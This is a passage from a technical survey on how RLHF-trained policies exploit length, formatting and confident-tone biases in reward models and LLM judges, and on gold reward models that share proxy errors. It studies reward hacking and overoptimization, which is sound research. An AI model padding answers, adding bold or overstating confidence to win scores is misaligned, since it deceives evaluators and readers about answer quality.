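The first part is the usual comparison loss, applied to the sum of the quality score $r^Q$ and the length score $r^L$. The second pushes the quality score's correlation $\rho$ with answer length $L$ toward zero and the length score's correlation with $L$ toward one. The third keeps the weights of the two outputs, $W_Q$ and $W_L$, at right angles, so that they draw on different information in the network. Setting $W_Q$ to zero would satisfy both penalties, so the researchers normalized the weights to prevent this.

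Kendall's rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.422 for the ordinary reward model to 0.008 for the quality output. This shows that the loss worked as intended on the audit set, but not that policies trained with it are better.

Chen and colleagues trained many policies with each reward model, varying the KL penalty, the learning rate and other settings. They took up to three checkpoints from each run and had GPT-4 compare them with the starting model on 300 prompts. They then plotted each checkpoint's win score against its average answer length. The Pareto front connects the checkpoints that no other checkpoint of equal or shorter length beats. A better method should have a higher front, meaning a higher score at the same length.

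A plot of win rate against answer length can show whether a fix does more than make answers longer. If it doesn't, its points lie along the baseline's front, not above it. If a fix shortens answers, researchers can compare it with an unfixed policy that writes equally short ones, for example because of a stronger KL penalty, without estimating how much the judge values length.

Policies trained with the quality output had the higher front wherever answers averaged at least 210 tokens, slightly below the starting model's average of 220. This held for both reinforcement learning algorithms that Chen and colleagues tried. The baselines had the advantage of a larger search, which included length penalties and reward clipping, which caps extreme rewards. A length penalty also raised the baseline's front, but by less. In the human study, which compared policies with similar average lengths, raters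 preferred those trained with *ODIN*'s quality output at all three lengths tested, by wider margins at greater lengths.

The plot requires dozens of training runs instead of one. Picking the best of many noisy scores also overstates how good the best policy is, and a method with more checkpoints has more chances at a lucky score, though here that favored the baselines.

Two policies with the same average length can also differ in length on most prompts. Suppose the judge's log-odds of preferring an answer change by $0.9\tanh(\Delta/100)$ when it is $\Delta$ tokens longer than its opponent. If one policy writes 100 tokens more than the other on 80% of prompts and 400 fewer on the remaining 20%, their average lengths are equal, but the first policy wins 59% of comparisons with answers that are no better. The judge's preference levels off as the length difference grows, so the losses from the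 much shorter answers don't offset the gains from the longer ones.

Dubois and colleagues tried another simple method, which averages two win rates, one for prompts where the model's answer was longer than the baseline's and one for prompts where it was shorter. This raised the correlation with Arena ratings only to 0.95, and the truncation trick still added 40.8 points to the score, compared with 8.5 points under the regression. If a model's answers are almost always longer or almost always shorter, one of the two groups has very few prompts, and a few verdicts can largely determine the result.

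### Matching the length of each pair

Researchers can avoid the problem with averages by keeping only the pairs whose answers are almost equally long. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, used this method to test a fix that trains the reward model to score an answer and its paraphrase similarly. They drew 64 answers to each prompt and used either the fixed or an ordinary reward model to pick the best. In another setup, they fine-tuned a policy on the answers each reward model picked. Llama-3-70B judged the results, and policies using the fixed reward model won up to 59% of comparisons.

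For the check, Wu and colleagues kept only pairs of answers whose lengths differed by at most three tokens, and discarded pairs with identical answers. The fixed reward model's picks won 58% of these comparisons on prompts from RewardBench and 57% on prompts from UltraFeedback, another preference dataset. The fine-tuned policy won 52%. Length can hardly explain these results, since three tokens are only a few words.

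However, the check left only 100 to 250 pairs in each setting, out of roughly 3,000 prompts, so the standard error of each win rate is between 3 and 5 points. The 58% and 57% win rates are moderate evidence of an advantage at equal length, while the 52% is compatible with no advantage. The matched pairs may also be unusual. Prompts that call for brief answers are more likely to produce a match, and the check excludes the prompts on which the fix changed length the most, so it would miss any unwanted effect there.

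Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, proposed keeping every prompt and changing the baseline's answer instead. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, compares each tested answer with a baseline answer from the same length range. They used it to evaluate Tülu 2 models before and after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reinforcement learning step. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO improved the win rate at all three model sizes, but the gain was smaller on AdapAlpaca than on ordinary AlpacaEval, so length accounted for only part of the ordinary gain.

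A third option is to put the length in the prompt. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that many requests have no correct length. A question about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages, depending on where the reader will see the answer. The paper therefore adds a word limit to each of 802 AlpacaEval prompts. The limit is the length of the shortest answer from three strong models, and that answer is also the baseline. Any answer over the limit loses automatically, and a judge compares the rest with the baseline.

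The resulting score mixes quality with compliance with the length limit. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo won 29.2% of comparisons and Llama 3 70B won 38.5%. However, GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit on 49.3% of prompts, compared with 10.2% for Llama. Dividing each win rate by the share of answers within the limit gives about 58% for GPT-4 Turbo and 43% for Llama, which reverses the order. The two models stayed within the limit on different prompts, so the adjusted figures aren't strictly comparable. But a fix that only trains a policy to stay within the limit could raise its score on this benchmark without improving the content of its answers.

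### What variation across prompts can't separate

The regression estimates the effect of length by comparing instructions on which the model wrote relatively long answers with instructions on which it wrote relatively short ones, because the data don't include the same model answering the same instruction at two lengths. This works only if the quality of the answers doesn't also vary with their length.

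Suppose a judge has no length bias. On half the prompts, a policy's answers contain more useful content than the baseline's, which makes them longer by a normalized difference of 1 and better by 0.5 in log-odds. On the other half, the two models' answers are equal in length and quality. The policy's raw win rate is 56%, and its advantage comes entirely from better answers. If we ignore the instruction term, the regression attributes that advantage to length, because it appears only when the policy's answers are longer. The corrected win rate is therefore 50%.

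The correction can also remove too little of the length bias when a policy pads its weaker answers. Suppose the judge favors length, with a true coefficient of 0.9, and the policy pads its answers on the half of the prompts it handles badly. These answers are longer by a normalized difference of 1 and worse by 0.5. The judge's preference for length slightly outweighs the lower quality, so the raw win rate is 52%. The regression estimates a length coefficient of only 0.24 and a corrected win rate of 50%. A judge without the bias would have given 44%.

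The instruction term helps only if these differences follow the baseline's difficulty with each prompt. A tested model's own strengths and weaknesses often won't.

The regression also works poorly when a policy writes longer answers on nearly every prompt, as a policy trained against a reward model that favors length often does. If its answers average 300 tokens more than the baseline's, and the difference has a standard deviation of 100, the normalized difference is between 2 and 4 on about two-thirds of prompts. The tanh function maps this range to 0.96 to 1.00, so the length term is almost constant and the regression can't separate its effect from that of the model term. Because the length coefficient is penalized, the regression tends to attribute the effect to the model, and the corrected win rate can stay close to the raw one. The verbosity test suggests that this problem isn't always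 severe, since the correction removed most of GPT-4 Turbo's extra wins under the verbose prompt.

For a policy that writes short answers, the corrected win rate estimates how it would do with longer answers that it did not write. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 1,140 characters per answer, compared with 2,049 for GPT-4 Turbo. Its corrected win rate of 30.2% estimates how it would do with answers almost twice as long, assuming their quality kept pace. When a fix shortens answers, a higher corrected score may depend on the same extrapolation.

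### Length that carries information

Both the regression and length matching treat length as a nuisance variable, but answers are often longer because they contain more information. Hu and colleagues divide the quality a judge perceives into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and freedom from toxic language. Information mass is the amount of information in an answer, which they measure by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the prompt.

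Hu and colleagues repeated each GPT-4 answer three times, which tripled the length but added no information. The repeated answers won less than half of their comparisons with the originals. Answers filled with broad, unrelated details also did much worse than the originals. But when GPT-4 was asked for a comprehensive answer, that answer beat the ordinary one, which beat a concise one. The judge seems to have rewarded added content rather than the number of tokens. The researchers then wrote a prompt asking for detailed, relevant and logical answers, which raised GPT-4's raw win rate on AlpacaEval from 50% to 70.2%.

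A length correction removes credit the policy deserved if the added content helped the reader. A policy that learns to cover an important exception will write more on the prompts where the exception matters, and the regression will count part of that improvement as a length effect. Comparisons at equal length show which policy uses a given amount of space better, but they don't show which is better at choosing how much to write.

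Hu and colleagues' results don't prove that readers benefited from the added content. The same GPT-4 model served as baseline and judge, and information that GPT-4 rewards may be of little use to the person asking. In one of their examples, which asked whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 preferred the long answer while people preferred the short one. So when a length correction lowers a win rate, it may have removed a bias, a real benefit or some of each.

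### Features the correction leaves in place

Even if the regression estimated the effect of length perfectly, the score would still reflect other surface features. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes a "concreteness bias" toward answers with citations, numbers and technical terms, whether or not the details are correct. A policy can add such details without making its answers longer.

The regression has no term for features other than length, such as a confident tone. If a fix makes answers more confident by about the same amount on every prompt, the judge's preference for confidence ends up in the model term, which is counted as quality in the corrected win rate. Dubois and colleagues note that researchers can add other features to the regression, and Chatbot Arena's operators later applied a similar adjustment to human votes. But researchers can only adjust for features they think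 to measure, and each one raises the same problem of separating style from quality.

When a fix moves exploitation from length to another feature, correcting for length can make the false gain larger. The invented fix from earlier made answers slightly worse, 50 tokens shorter and one point more confident, yet won 59.9% of comparisons. The shorter answers lowered its log-odds of winning by 0.2, and the confident tone raised them by 0.7. Even a perfect length correction would restore the 0.2 but leave the 0.7, raising the win rate to 64.6%. As Lamparth and colleagues note, length-controlled AlpacaEval doesn't report changes in features that the fix was not aimed at, so readers couldn't detect the shift from the score.

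Published gains can remain uncertain even after correcting win rates for length. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata et al., 2024) combined the useful parts of several DPO variants, one of which adjusts for answer length. The method raised the corrected win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 22.92% to 51.66%, or by about 1.3 in log-odds. Taken at face value, this result made the model about equal to GPT-4 Turbo. If the correction worked, length explains little of the gain, but the judge may still have overrated other features that the policy learned. A reward model labeled the preference pairs, so any preference it shared with the judge could have raised the score. Zhao and colleagues also used AlpacaEval results to choose between loss functions, so some of the gain may come from fitting the method to this judge and the benchmark's 805 instructions.

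## Formatting and confident tone as sources of false gains

A policy can add bold text, lists, headings, emojis and confident wording to almost any answer, and many reward models and LLM judges overrate at least some of these features. Correcting for length removes almost none of the increase in a judge's score due to bold text, because bolding a phrase in Markdown, the plain-text notation that chat models use for formatting, adds only four asterisks.

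### How formatting enters the reward model and the judge

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong et al., 2024) compared the preferred and rejected answers in four preference datasets. Both Chatbot Arena voters and GPT-4 tended to prefer answers with bold text, lists, exclamation marks and affirmative openings such as "Sure". GPT-4's preferences were typically stronger, and it also favored emojis and links, which the Arena voters did not. A reward model trained on either set of choices can learn to score answers higher for having these features. The pattern was weaker in UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 also labeled, possibly because it rated helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following separately.

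Formatted answers may also have better content, so Zhang and colleagues built pairs that differed only in format. They collected answers from open models, removed one formatting feature at a time, and had GPT-4 Turbo and several reward models compare the two versions. Each figure below is the percentage of 200 comparisons won by the version with the feature, counting each tie as half a win.

| Feature | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | ArmoRM | FsfairX | OffsetBias |
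|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 89.5 | 98 | 95.5 | 77.5 |
| List | 71–76 | 50.5 | 68.5 | 84 |
| Emoji | 86.8 | 55 | 15 | 28 |
| Exclamation mark | 80.5 | 34.5 | 28.5 | 38 |
| Link | 87.3 | 27 | 64.5 | 62 |
| Affirmative opening | 88.8 | 28.5 | 59.5 | 30.5 |

GPT-4 Turbo has a range for lists because two of the paper's tables disagree.

The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, favored all six features, but bold was the only one that all three reward models also clearly favored. A policy trained against FsfairX would tend to add bold and drop emojis. GPT-4 Turbo overrates both features, so adding bold inflates the policy's win rate and dropping emojis lowers it.

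OffsetBias is itself a fix, made by training FsfairX further on data designed to remove several biases, though not formatting bias. The preference for bold fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but the preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

Formatting can also outweigh a difference in content. Zhang and colleagues give two examples, which are too few to establish how often this happens. In one, GPT-4 compared two answers that both correctly calculated the length of a building's shadow. It preferred the more rigorous answer until bold text was added to the other.

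### From a few hundred pairs to a formatted policy

Zhang and colleagues tested how much biased data it takes to create such a preference. They removed formatted answers from a set of 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs, then added pairs in which the preferred answer had bold text or a list and the rejected one was the same answer without it. A reward model trained on the filtered data alone chose the bold version 57.5% of the time. This rose to 66% when bold pairs equaled 0.35% of the data, and to 88% at 0.7%, which is at most about 500 pairs. For lists, 0.14% of the data, or at most about 100 pairs, raised the rate from 51% to 71.5%.

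So few added pairs are probably enough to bias the reward model because nothing else in the filtered data relates to formatting. The two answers in each added pair differ only in formatting, so the model can lower its loss on them only by scoring the formatting itself. Ordinary data also includes formatted answers that lost their comparisons, which could offset the effect. But when Zhang and colleagues trained on the original UltraFeedback data, with nothing filtered or added, the reward model chose answers with bold text 89% of the time and answers with lists 92.5% of the time.

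Optimization then carried the preference into the policy. Under best-of-$n$ selection with a reward model biased toward both features, the share of answers with bold rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as $n$ grew, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Training had a larger effect on a model that had rarely used bold:

| Policy | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | Length-controlled win rate | GSM8K | MATH |
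|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% | 30.0% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% | 31.4% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% | 30.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% | 30.7% |

Offline DPO trains once on answers from the starting model. PPO and iterative DPO keep generating new answers for the reward model to score, which gives the policy more chances to learn what the reward model overrates.

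The length-controlled win rate more than tripled under iterative DPO, while scores on two math tests, GSM8K and MATH, changed much less. Formatting could explain part of the gain. GPT-4 Turbo preferred bold 89.5% of the time, which corresponds to 2.14 in log-odds and would raise a 10.2% chance of winning to about 49%. Since iterative DPO added bold to another 26.5% of answers, bold would account for about 10 of the 23 points gained. The same calculation for lists gives another 3 to 5 points. These estimates are probably too high, because a judge may give formatting more weight when the answers are otherwise the same.

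A policy can also reach a similar score with little bold text. Zhang and colleagues list a PPO policy from another project, trained from the same starting model with a different reward model. It had a length-controlled win rate of 33.4% and used bold in only 7.9% of its answers. However, it used lists in 57.4% of them, so formatting may still have raised its win rate.

To reduce formatting bias, Zhang and colleagues adapted the two-output reward model from *ODIN*, replacing length with counts of bold words and list items. The preference for bold fell to 50.5% and the preference for lists to 53%, with little loss of accuracy on RewardBench. Deleting every pair that contained a formatted answer also removed the preferences, but it discarded 57% of the data and lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points. When they reranked existing chat models with a debiased reward model, the Llama models fell and Claude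 and GPT-4 rose. These experiments don't test how a policy would behave when optimized against the debiased reward model.

### Judge scores and measured abilities

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) checked whether policies that judges prefer also do better on tests with known answers. They combined 19 existing benchmarks into SOS-Bench, which measures world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They then compared its results with those from Arena-Hard-Auto, where an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 500 questions with a baseline's answers. The table shows three Llama 3 8B models, each fine-tuned on a different dataset, before and after DPO.

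| Fine-tuning data | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

The judge's score rose in all three cases, while world knowledge fell by 1 to 1.8 points, with a margin of error of about half a point on each score. The changes in instruction following were within the margins of error of about 3.5 points. Safety improved substantially only for the Magpie model. The judge's score may have risen because the answers were clearer or more useful, which these tests don't measure, but the increase isn't evidence that DPO made the models more factual.

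Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena ratings, but at only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with reference answers. With eight models, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.9, so the weak agreement could be due to chance.

Feuer and colleagues asked judges to rate style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness separately before giving an overall verdict. Averaged over four judges, the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. These correlations don't show that style determined the verdict, because each judge produced all of its own ratings and its overall impression may have influenced its style rating.

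Feuer and colleagues provide better evidence about causes. They took the answers of their highest-scoring model, changed them in one way at a time, and measured how much the Arena-Hard score fell. It fell by 13% when they changed one important fact in each answer, 8% when they made the language repetitive, 63% when they compressed the answers, and 96% when they made the tone obnoxious and sarcastic.

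The judge in this test, GPT-4o mini, may have missed many of the factual errors. A single wrong fact is also a smaller change than a hostile tone throughout, and compression can remove useful content. The result still matters for evaluating fixes, because this judge would score a policy only slightly lower if it became somewhat less accurate but kept a polished tone.

### Wrong answers in a better style

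*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a reward model scores a correct answer higher than an incorrect one with a more attractive style. The benchmark has a correct and an incorrect answer to each chat, math and code prompt, and an appropriate and an inappropriate answer to each safety prompt. Each answer has a concise version, a detailed version in plain text, and a detailed version with Markdown. Comparing each correct version with each incorrect version gives nine results.

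"Normal" accuracy is the average over the three comparisons in which both answers have the same style. "Easy" accuracy covers the three in which the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and "hard" accuracy covers the three in which the incorrect answer does. Skywork-Reward, one of the leading reward models at the time, averaged 70.1% overall but only 46.6% on the hard comparisons, worse than guessing. If the overall figure weights the three groups equally, it averaged about 82% on the other two.

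In one example, a reward model scored explanations of Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment that illustrates quantum superposition. It gave a correct explanation 4.48 and a version that wrongly said "entanglement" 4.47. Adding a clause to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66.

Hard accuracy mixes the effects of length and formatting, because two of its three comparisons set a concise correct answer against a detailed wrong one. In the chat portion, the concise answers averaged 40 tokens and the detailed wrong ones more than 400. Only the comparison between detailed plain text and detailed Markdown comes close to testing formatting alone. A fix that reduces length bias could therefore raise hard accuracy without changing how the reward model treats bold or lists.

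An audit set can also accidentally reward a formatting shortcut. In RewardBench's math pairs, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, while the incorrect one puts it under a Markdown heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the math, a reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%, which shows that the original score had partly measured whether the model detected the box.

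### Stated confidence

A reward model can overrate confidence in the same way. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) had reward models compare two copies of the same RewardBench answer, each with a confidence score appended on a scale from 0 to 10. One copy had a score from 7 to 10 and the other a score from 0 to 3. The models consistently favored the copy with the higher confidence score, whether the answer was the preferred or the rejected one in the original pair.

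The error is visible in the results for rejected answers. Although a reward model may be right to favor high confidence when an answer is good, it should favor low confidence when the answer is bad. In another test, Leng and colleagues attached low confidence to the preferred answer and high confidence to the rejected one, and the reward models chose the rejected answer much more often than before.

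Training does not always pass this preference on. Leng and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy, on six sets of questions. When Llama 3 8B answered without reasoning first, ordinary PPO reduced the error on four sets and increased it on two. When a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score, so that the reward model scored the stated confidence along with the answer, PPO increased the error on five of the six sets.

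One of their fixes changes the reward during PPO. It removes the stated confidence from an answer, obtains the reward $\hat r$ for what remains, and then calculates

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)\,(s - 0.5)$$

where $\bar r$ is a running average of recent rewards and $s$ the stated confidence, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. An answer that scores 1 point above the average gains 0.8 if it states 90% confidence, while one that scores 1 point below loses 0.8. The other fix trains the reward model to prefer high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones. Both reduced calibration error relative to ordinary PPO on all six sets. However, both treat the reward model's scores or people's preferences as a stand-in for correctness, so a well-formatted wrong answer could still earn a bonus for confidence.

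LLM judge scores showed almost none of this improvement. On Arena-Hard, the Llama policy scored 14.6 after ordinary PPO and 14.1 and 13.7 with the two fixes. This isn't surprising, since Arena-Hard doesn't require confidence scores, but anyone who evaluated the fixes by judge score alone would have concluded that they did nothing. A judge that gives higher scores to assured wording could also cause the opposite error, by rewarding the overconfidence that a length penalty caused in the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues.

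However, Leng and colleagues expressed certainty with an appended number, which is unusual, so their comparisons don't show how strongly reward models favor confident phrasing in ordinary prose.

### Newer judges disagree about Markdown

Soumik tested five judges on 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose, and showed each pair in both orders. The score is the share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for prose. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 +0.68, Llama 3.3 70B +0.40 and GPT-4o +0.10. Each judge's preference for Markdown was about as strong as or stronger than its preference for length in his other test. It was far stronger for Claude Sonnet 4, which slightly favored shorter answers.

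The choice of judge can therefore decide whether a fix appears to work. Suppose a fix makes a policy use Markdown on an extra quarter of prompts without changing the content, while the comparison policy answers those prompts in plain prose. With ties counted as half a win, the fixed policy would have a win rate of about 59.5% under Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 51% under GPT-4o.

GPT-4o was nearly neutral toward Markdown in Soumik's test, whereas GPT-4 Turbo strongly preferred bold text in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The newer model may be less biased, but the tests also differed, since one removed a single feature and the other compared whole formatting styles. In Feuer and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's style ratings tracked its overall verdicts almost perfectly. This is consistent with Soumik's result, because style ratings can reflect tone, structure and word choice while depending little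 on Markdown.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), a benchmark of judge biases, reports that most of the judges it tested still had many kinds of severe bias. Soumik's judges date from 2024 and 2025, so his scores may not hold for newer versions.

### Separating useful formatting from bias

Formatting is part of an answer's quality when it helps the reader. Numbered steps make a repair easier to follow, a table makes products easier to compare, and headings help people find their place in a long explanation. In other cases, formatting adds almost nothing. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the prompt asked for the category of a news headline. Both answers were "Arts & Culture", and GPT-4 preferred the one in bold.

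Researchers can test a judge by rewriting an answer's format while keeping its content fixed. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines an unbiased judge as one whose expected score stays the same under such a rewrite:

$$\mathbb{E}[s(T(x))] = \mathbb{E}[s(x)]$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $T(x)$ the version with a different surface form, and $s$ the judge's score. This definition is too strict when formatting helps, because it counts any credit for a clearer layout as bias. A better baseline is how strongly readers prefer one version over the other. Soumik had two people compare 30 of his pairs, and they chose Markdown 57% of the time on average. Four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. With so few pairs, people's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 70%, so only the most biased judges clearly favor Markdown more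 than people do.

The same method applies to a fix. Suppose a judge gives the fixed policy a win rate of 62%, which is 0.49 in log-odds. After researchers remove the formatting from both policies' answers, the win rate falls to 54%, or 0.16, so formatting contributed 0.33. If readers prefer the formatted answers to the plain versions only 52% of the time, formatting's benefit to readers is 0.08. Adding the 0.16 for content gives 0.24, a win rate of about 56%. In this example, most of the credit for formatting was undeserved, but the fix still improved the answers. The calculation assumes that the comparison policy used little formatting and that the effects of format and content add up.

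Some tests apply the same formatting change to both answers, so researchers don't have to decide how much a format is worth. Wu and colleagues did this with quotation marks and extra spaces around punctuation. Such changes may make the answers slightly worse, but they affect both equally, so the ranking should not change. This tests whether a reward model's rankings are stable, but not whether the model gives too much credit when only one answer has the better format.

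All of these methods depend on rewrites that preserve content. Language models often write these rewrites, and *VoirDire* (2026) warns that those in one widely used set, which add rich formatting or references, can also rephrase or expand the answer. One rewrite in *Inside the Unfair Judge* inserts a plausible academic citation. If the source doesn't exist or doesn't support the point, the rewrite has added a false claim, and a judge should lower the answer's score.

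Changes in confidence have a similar problem, because "this is certainly true" and "this may be true" make different claims. Testing the effect of confidence therefore requires answers whose correctness is known, so that evaluators can check whether the judge rewards certainty only when it is justified. A short script can remove bold and emojis without changing any words. Lists are harder because turning them into readable prose requires adding connecting words, and someone has to check that these don't change the argument.

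## Gold evaluators that share the proxy's errors

Many studies of overoptimization measure quality with a gold reward model, usually larger than the proxy, instead of an LLM judge. But the gold model is also a trained network, and if it shares an error with the proxy, outputs that exploit the error are scored as better than they are. Gold scores can therefore overstate the benefit of optimization and make a fix that removes a shared error look harmful.

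### Why researchers replaced people with a reward model

Gao and colleagues wanted to plot quality against optimization for many reward model sizes and amounts of training data. Human labels made this too expensive, because neighboring points on a curve differ little, so each point needs many comparisons. For example, separating a 52% win rate from 50% by two standard errors takes about 2,500 comparisons.

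"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a synthetic setup in which a gold model's score was treated as the truth. The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system trained with RLHF. A policy wrote two answers to each prompt, the gold model scored both, and the researchers marked the higher-scoring answer as preferred, however small the difference. They held back a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for validation and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

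*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used an evaluator cheap enough to test its formulas as well as fit them. The paper chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and only then ran the experiment at $n = 60{,}000$ to check the formula's prediction.

Gao and colleagues warn that their synthetic results might not transfer to real settings, for instance because reward models are substantially correlated with one another. Their gold and proxy models all used the GPT-3 architecture and started from GPT-3 language models. A proxy may learn the preferences of a similar model more easily than it would learn people's. If so, gold scores start to fall later in optimization than human ratings would, and the experiment understates overoptimization.

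A policy can go wrong because the proxy wrongly predicts what the labeler would choose, or because the labeler's choice doesn't match what people want. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is that their synthetic setup measures only the first problem. As an example of the second, they cite a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The people giving feedback approved of what they saw, so a gold model that reproduced their choices perfectly would also have scored it highly.

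### The gold and proxy models in later studies

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used this method to test ensembles. Their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, from AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for simulating RLHF. They built the proxies from Pythia, a family of open language models. Each ensemble had five members trained with the same data and settings but different random seeds. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement among people.

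The ensembles combined their five scores by using the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. With 44-million-parameter proxies and best-of-12,500 selection, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% without label noise and about 75% with it. The lowest-score and variance-penalty versions showed no overoptimization under best-of-$n$, but under PPO they also needed a small KL penalty to prevent it.

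Coste and colleagues also reported win rates as an extra measure of quality. With noisy labels, for example, the PPO policy trained with the variance penalty won 63% of comparisons with policies trained on single reward models. But they calculated the win rates from the gold scores, so an error in the gold model would affect both measures.

The sample answers illustrate how a gold score may miss factual errors. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model repeatedly said that the airport was a major hub. The policy with the variance penalty wrote a more varied answer but put the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. A small model makes such mistakes with any reward, and one sample is little evidence of how often they occur. Still, the higher average gold score is not evidence that the fix made answers more accurate.

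Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, kept the AlpacaFarm gold model and tested a different fix. Their method estimates how uncertain the proxy is about each score and lowers the reward accordingly:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - k\,\Lambda(x,y)$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the estimated variance of the score and $k$ sets the size of the penalty. Uncertainty should be greatest for answers unlike those in the training data, where the proxy is most likely to be wrong. Under best-of-$n$ selection, the penalty improved the gold score most at large $n$.

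For BSPO, which steers the policy away from tokens that are improbable under the reward model's training data, Dai and colleagues trained their own gold model from Llama 3 8B on 57,000 UltraFeedback preference pairs. The gold model then relabeled 30,000 examples for the proxies. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons when every token in an answer was plausible under the training data, and on 58.1% otherwise. This supports their diagnosis of where the proxy departs from the gold model, but it can't be used to find errors that both models share.

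| Study | Gold model | Proxy models | In common besides the gold model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3, 6B, human preferences | GPT-3, 3M to 3B | Model family |
| Coste and colleagues | LLaMA, 7B, human preferences | Pythia, 7M, 44M and 1.3B | AlpacaFarm instructions |
| Yang and colleagues | The same LLaMA model | Pythia, 70M | AlpacaFarm instructions |
| Dai and colleagues | Llama 3, 8B, GPT-4's preferences | GPT-2 Large, TinyLlama and ShearedLlama, 774M to 2.7B | Llama design in two of the three proxies |

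In every row, the most important link between the gold model and the proxy is the gold model's labels. If the gold model overrates lists, a proxy trained on its labels learns to overrate them too, even if the two models have nothing else in common. This could have happened in Dai and colleagues' experiment. The reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback strongly preferred bold text and lists. A gold model trained on the same data may well have similar preferences, and would then score extra formatting as an improvement.

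A simple reward can get surprisingly far with a gold model. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, wrote a reward function by hand and used StarlingRM-34B, a reward model trained on AI feedback, as the gold model. For open-ended questions, the reward was

$$\frac{\text{words}}{100} \times \frac{\text{unique three-word sequences}}{\text{all three-word sequences}} \times \text{relevance to the question}$$

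where relevance was the similarity between numerical representations of the question and the answer. For questions with a definite answer, they replaced length and relevance to the question with similarity to a reference answer.

When Kim and Seo rewarded length alone, the gold score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 training steps and then fell. Their full reward raised the gold score steadily on both datasets they tried, although it never checked whether answers to open-ended questions were true. In the gold model's favor, it stopped rewarding length when answers became repetitive or irrelevant, and longer, relevant answers may really have been better. But a rising gold score doesn't show that a proxy has learned anything more subtle than a few features such as length, repetition and relevance.

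### How a shared bias reverses the ranking of two fixes

A constructed example shows how much a shared bias can matter. Suppose the proxy score $P$ and the gold score $G$ of an answer are

$$P = Q + S + E_P, \qquad G = Q + S + E_G$$

where $Q$ is true quality, $S$ the bias that both models share, $E_P$ the proxy's private error, and $E_G$ the part of the gold model's error that the proxy doesn't reproduce. All four are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar model, in which an LLM judge's score is the sum of true reward, bias and noise. The version here also divides the error by whether the evaluator shares it.

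Best-of-16 selection keeps the answer with the highest $P$. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.766, so the chosen answer's proxy score is on average $1.766\,\sigma_P$ above the mean, where $\sigma_P$ is the standard deviation of $P$. Each part of the score contributes to this lead in proportion to its variance. Gao and colleagues derive the same rule for a proxy that equals the gold score plus noise. The expected gains are therefore

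$$\text{true gain} = 1.766\,\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_P}, \qquad \text{gold gain} = 1.766\,\frac{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_S^2}{\sigma_P}$$

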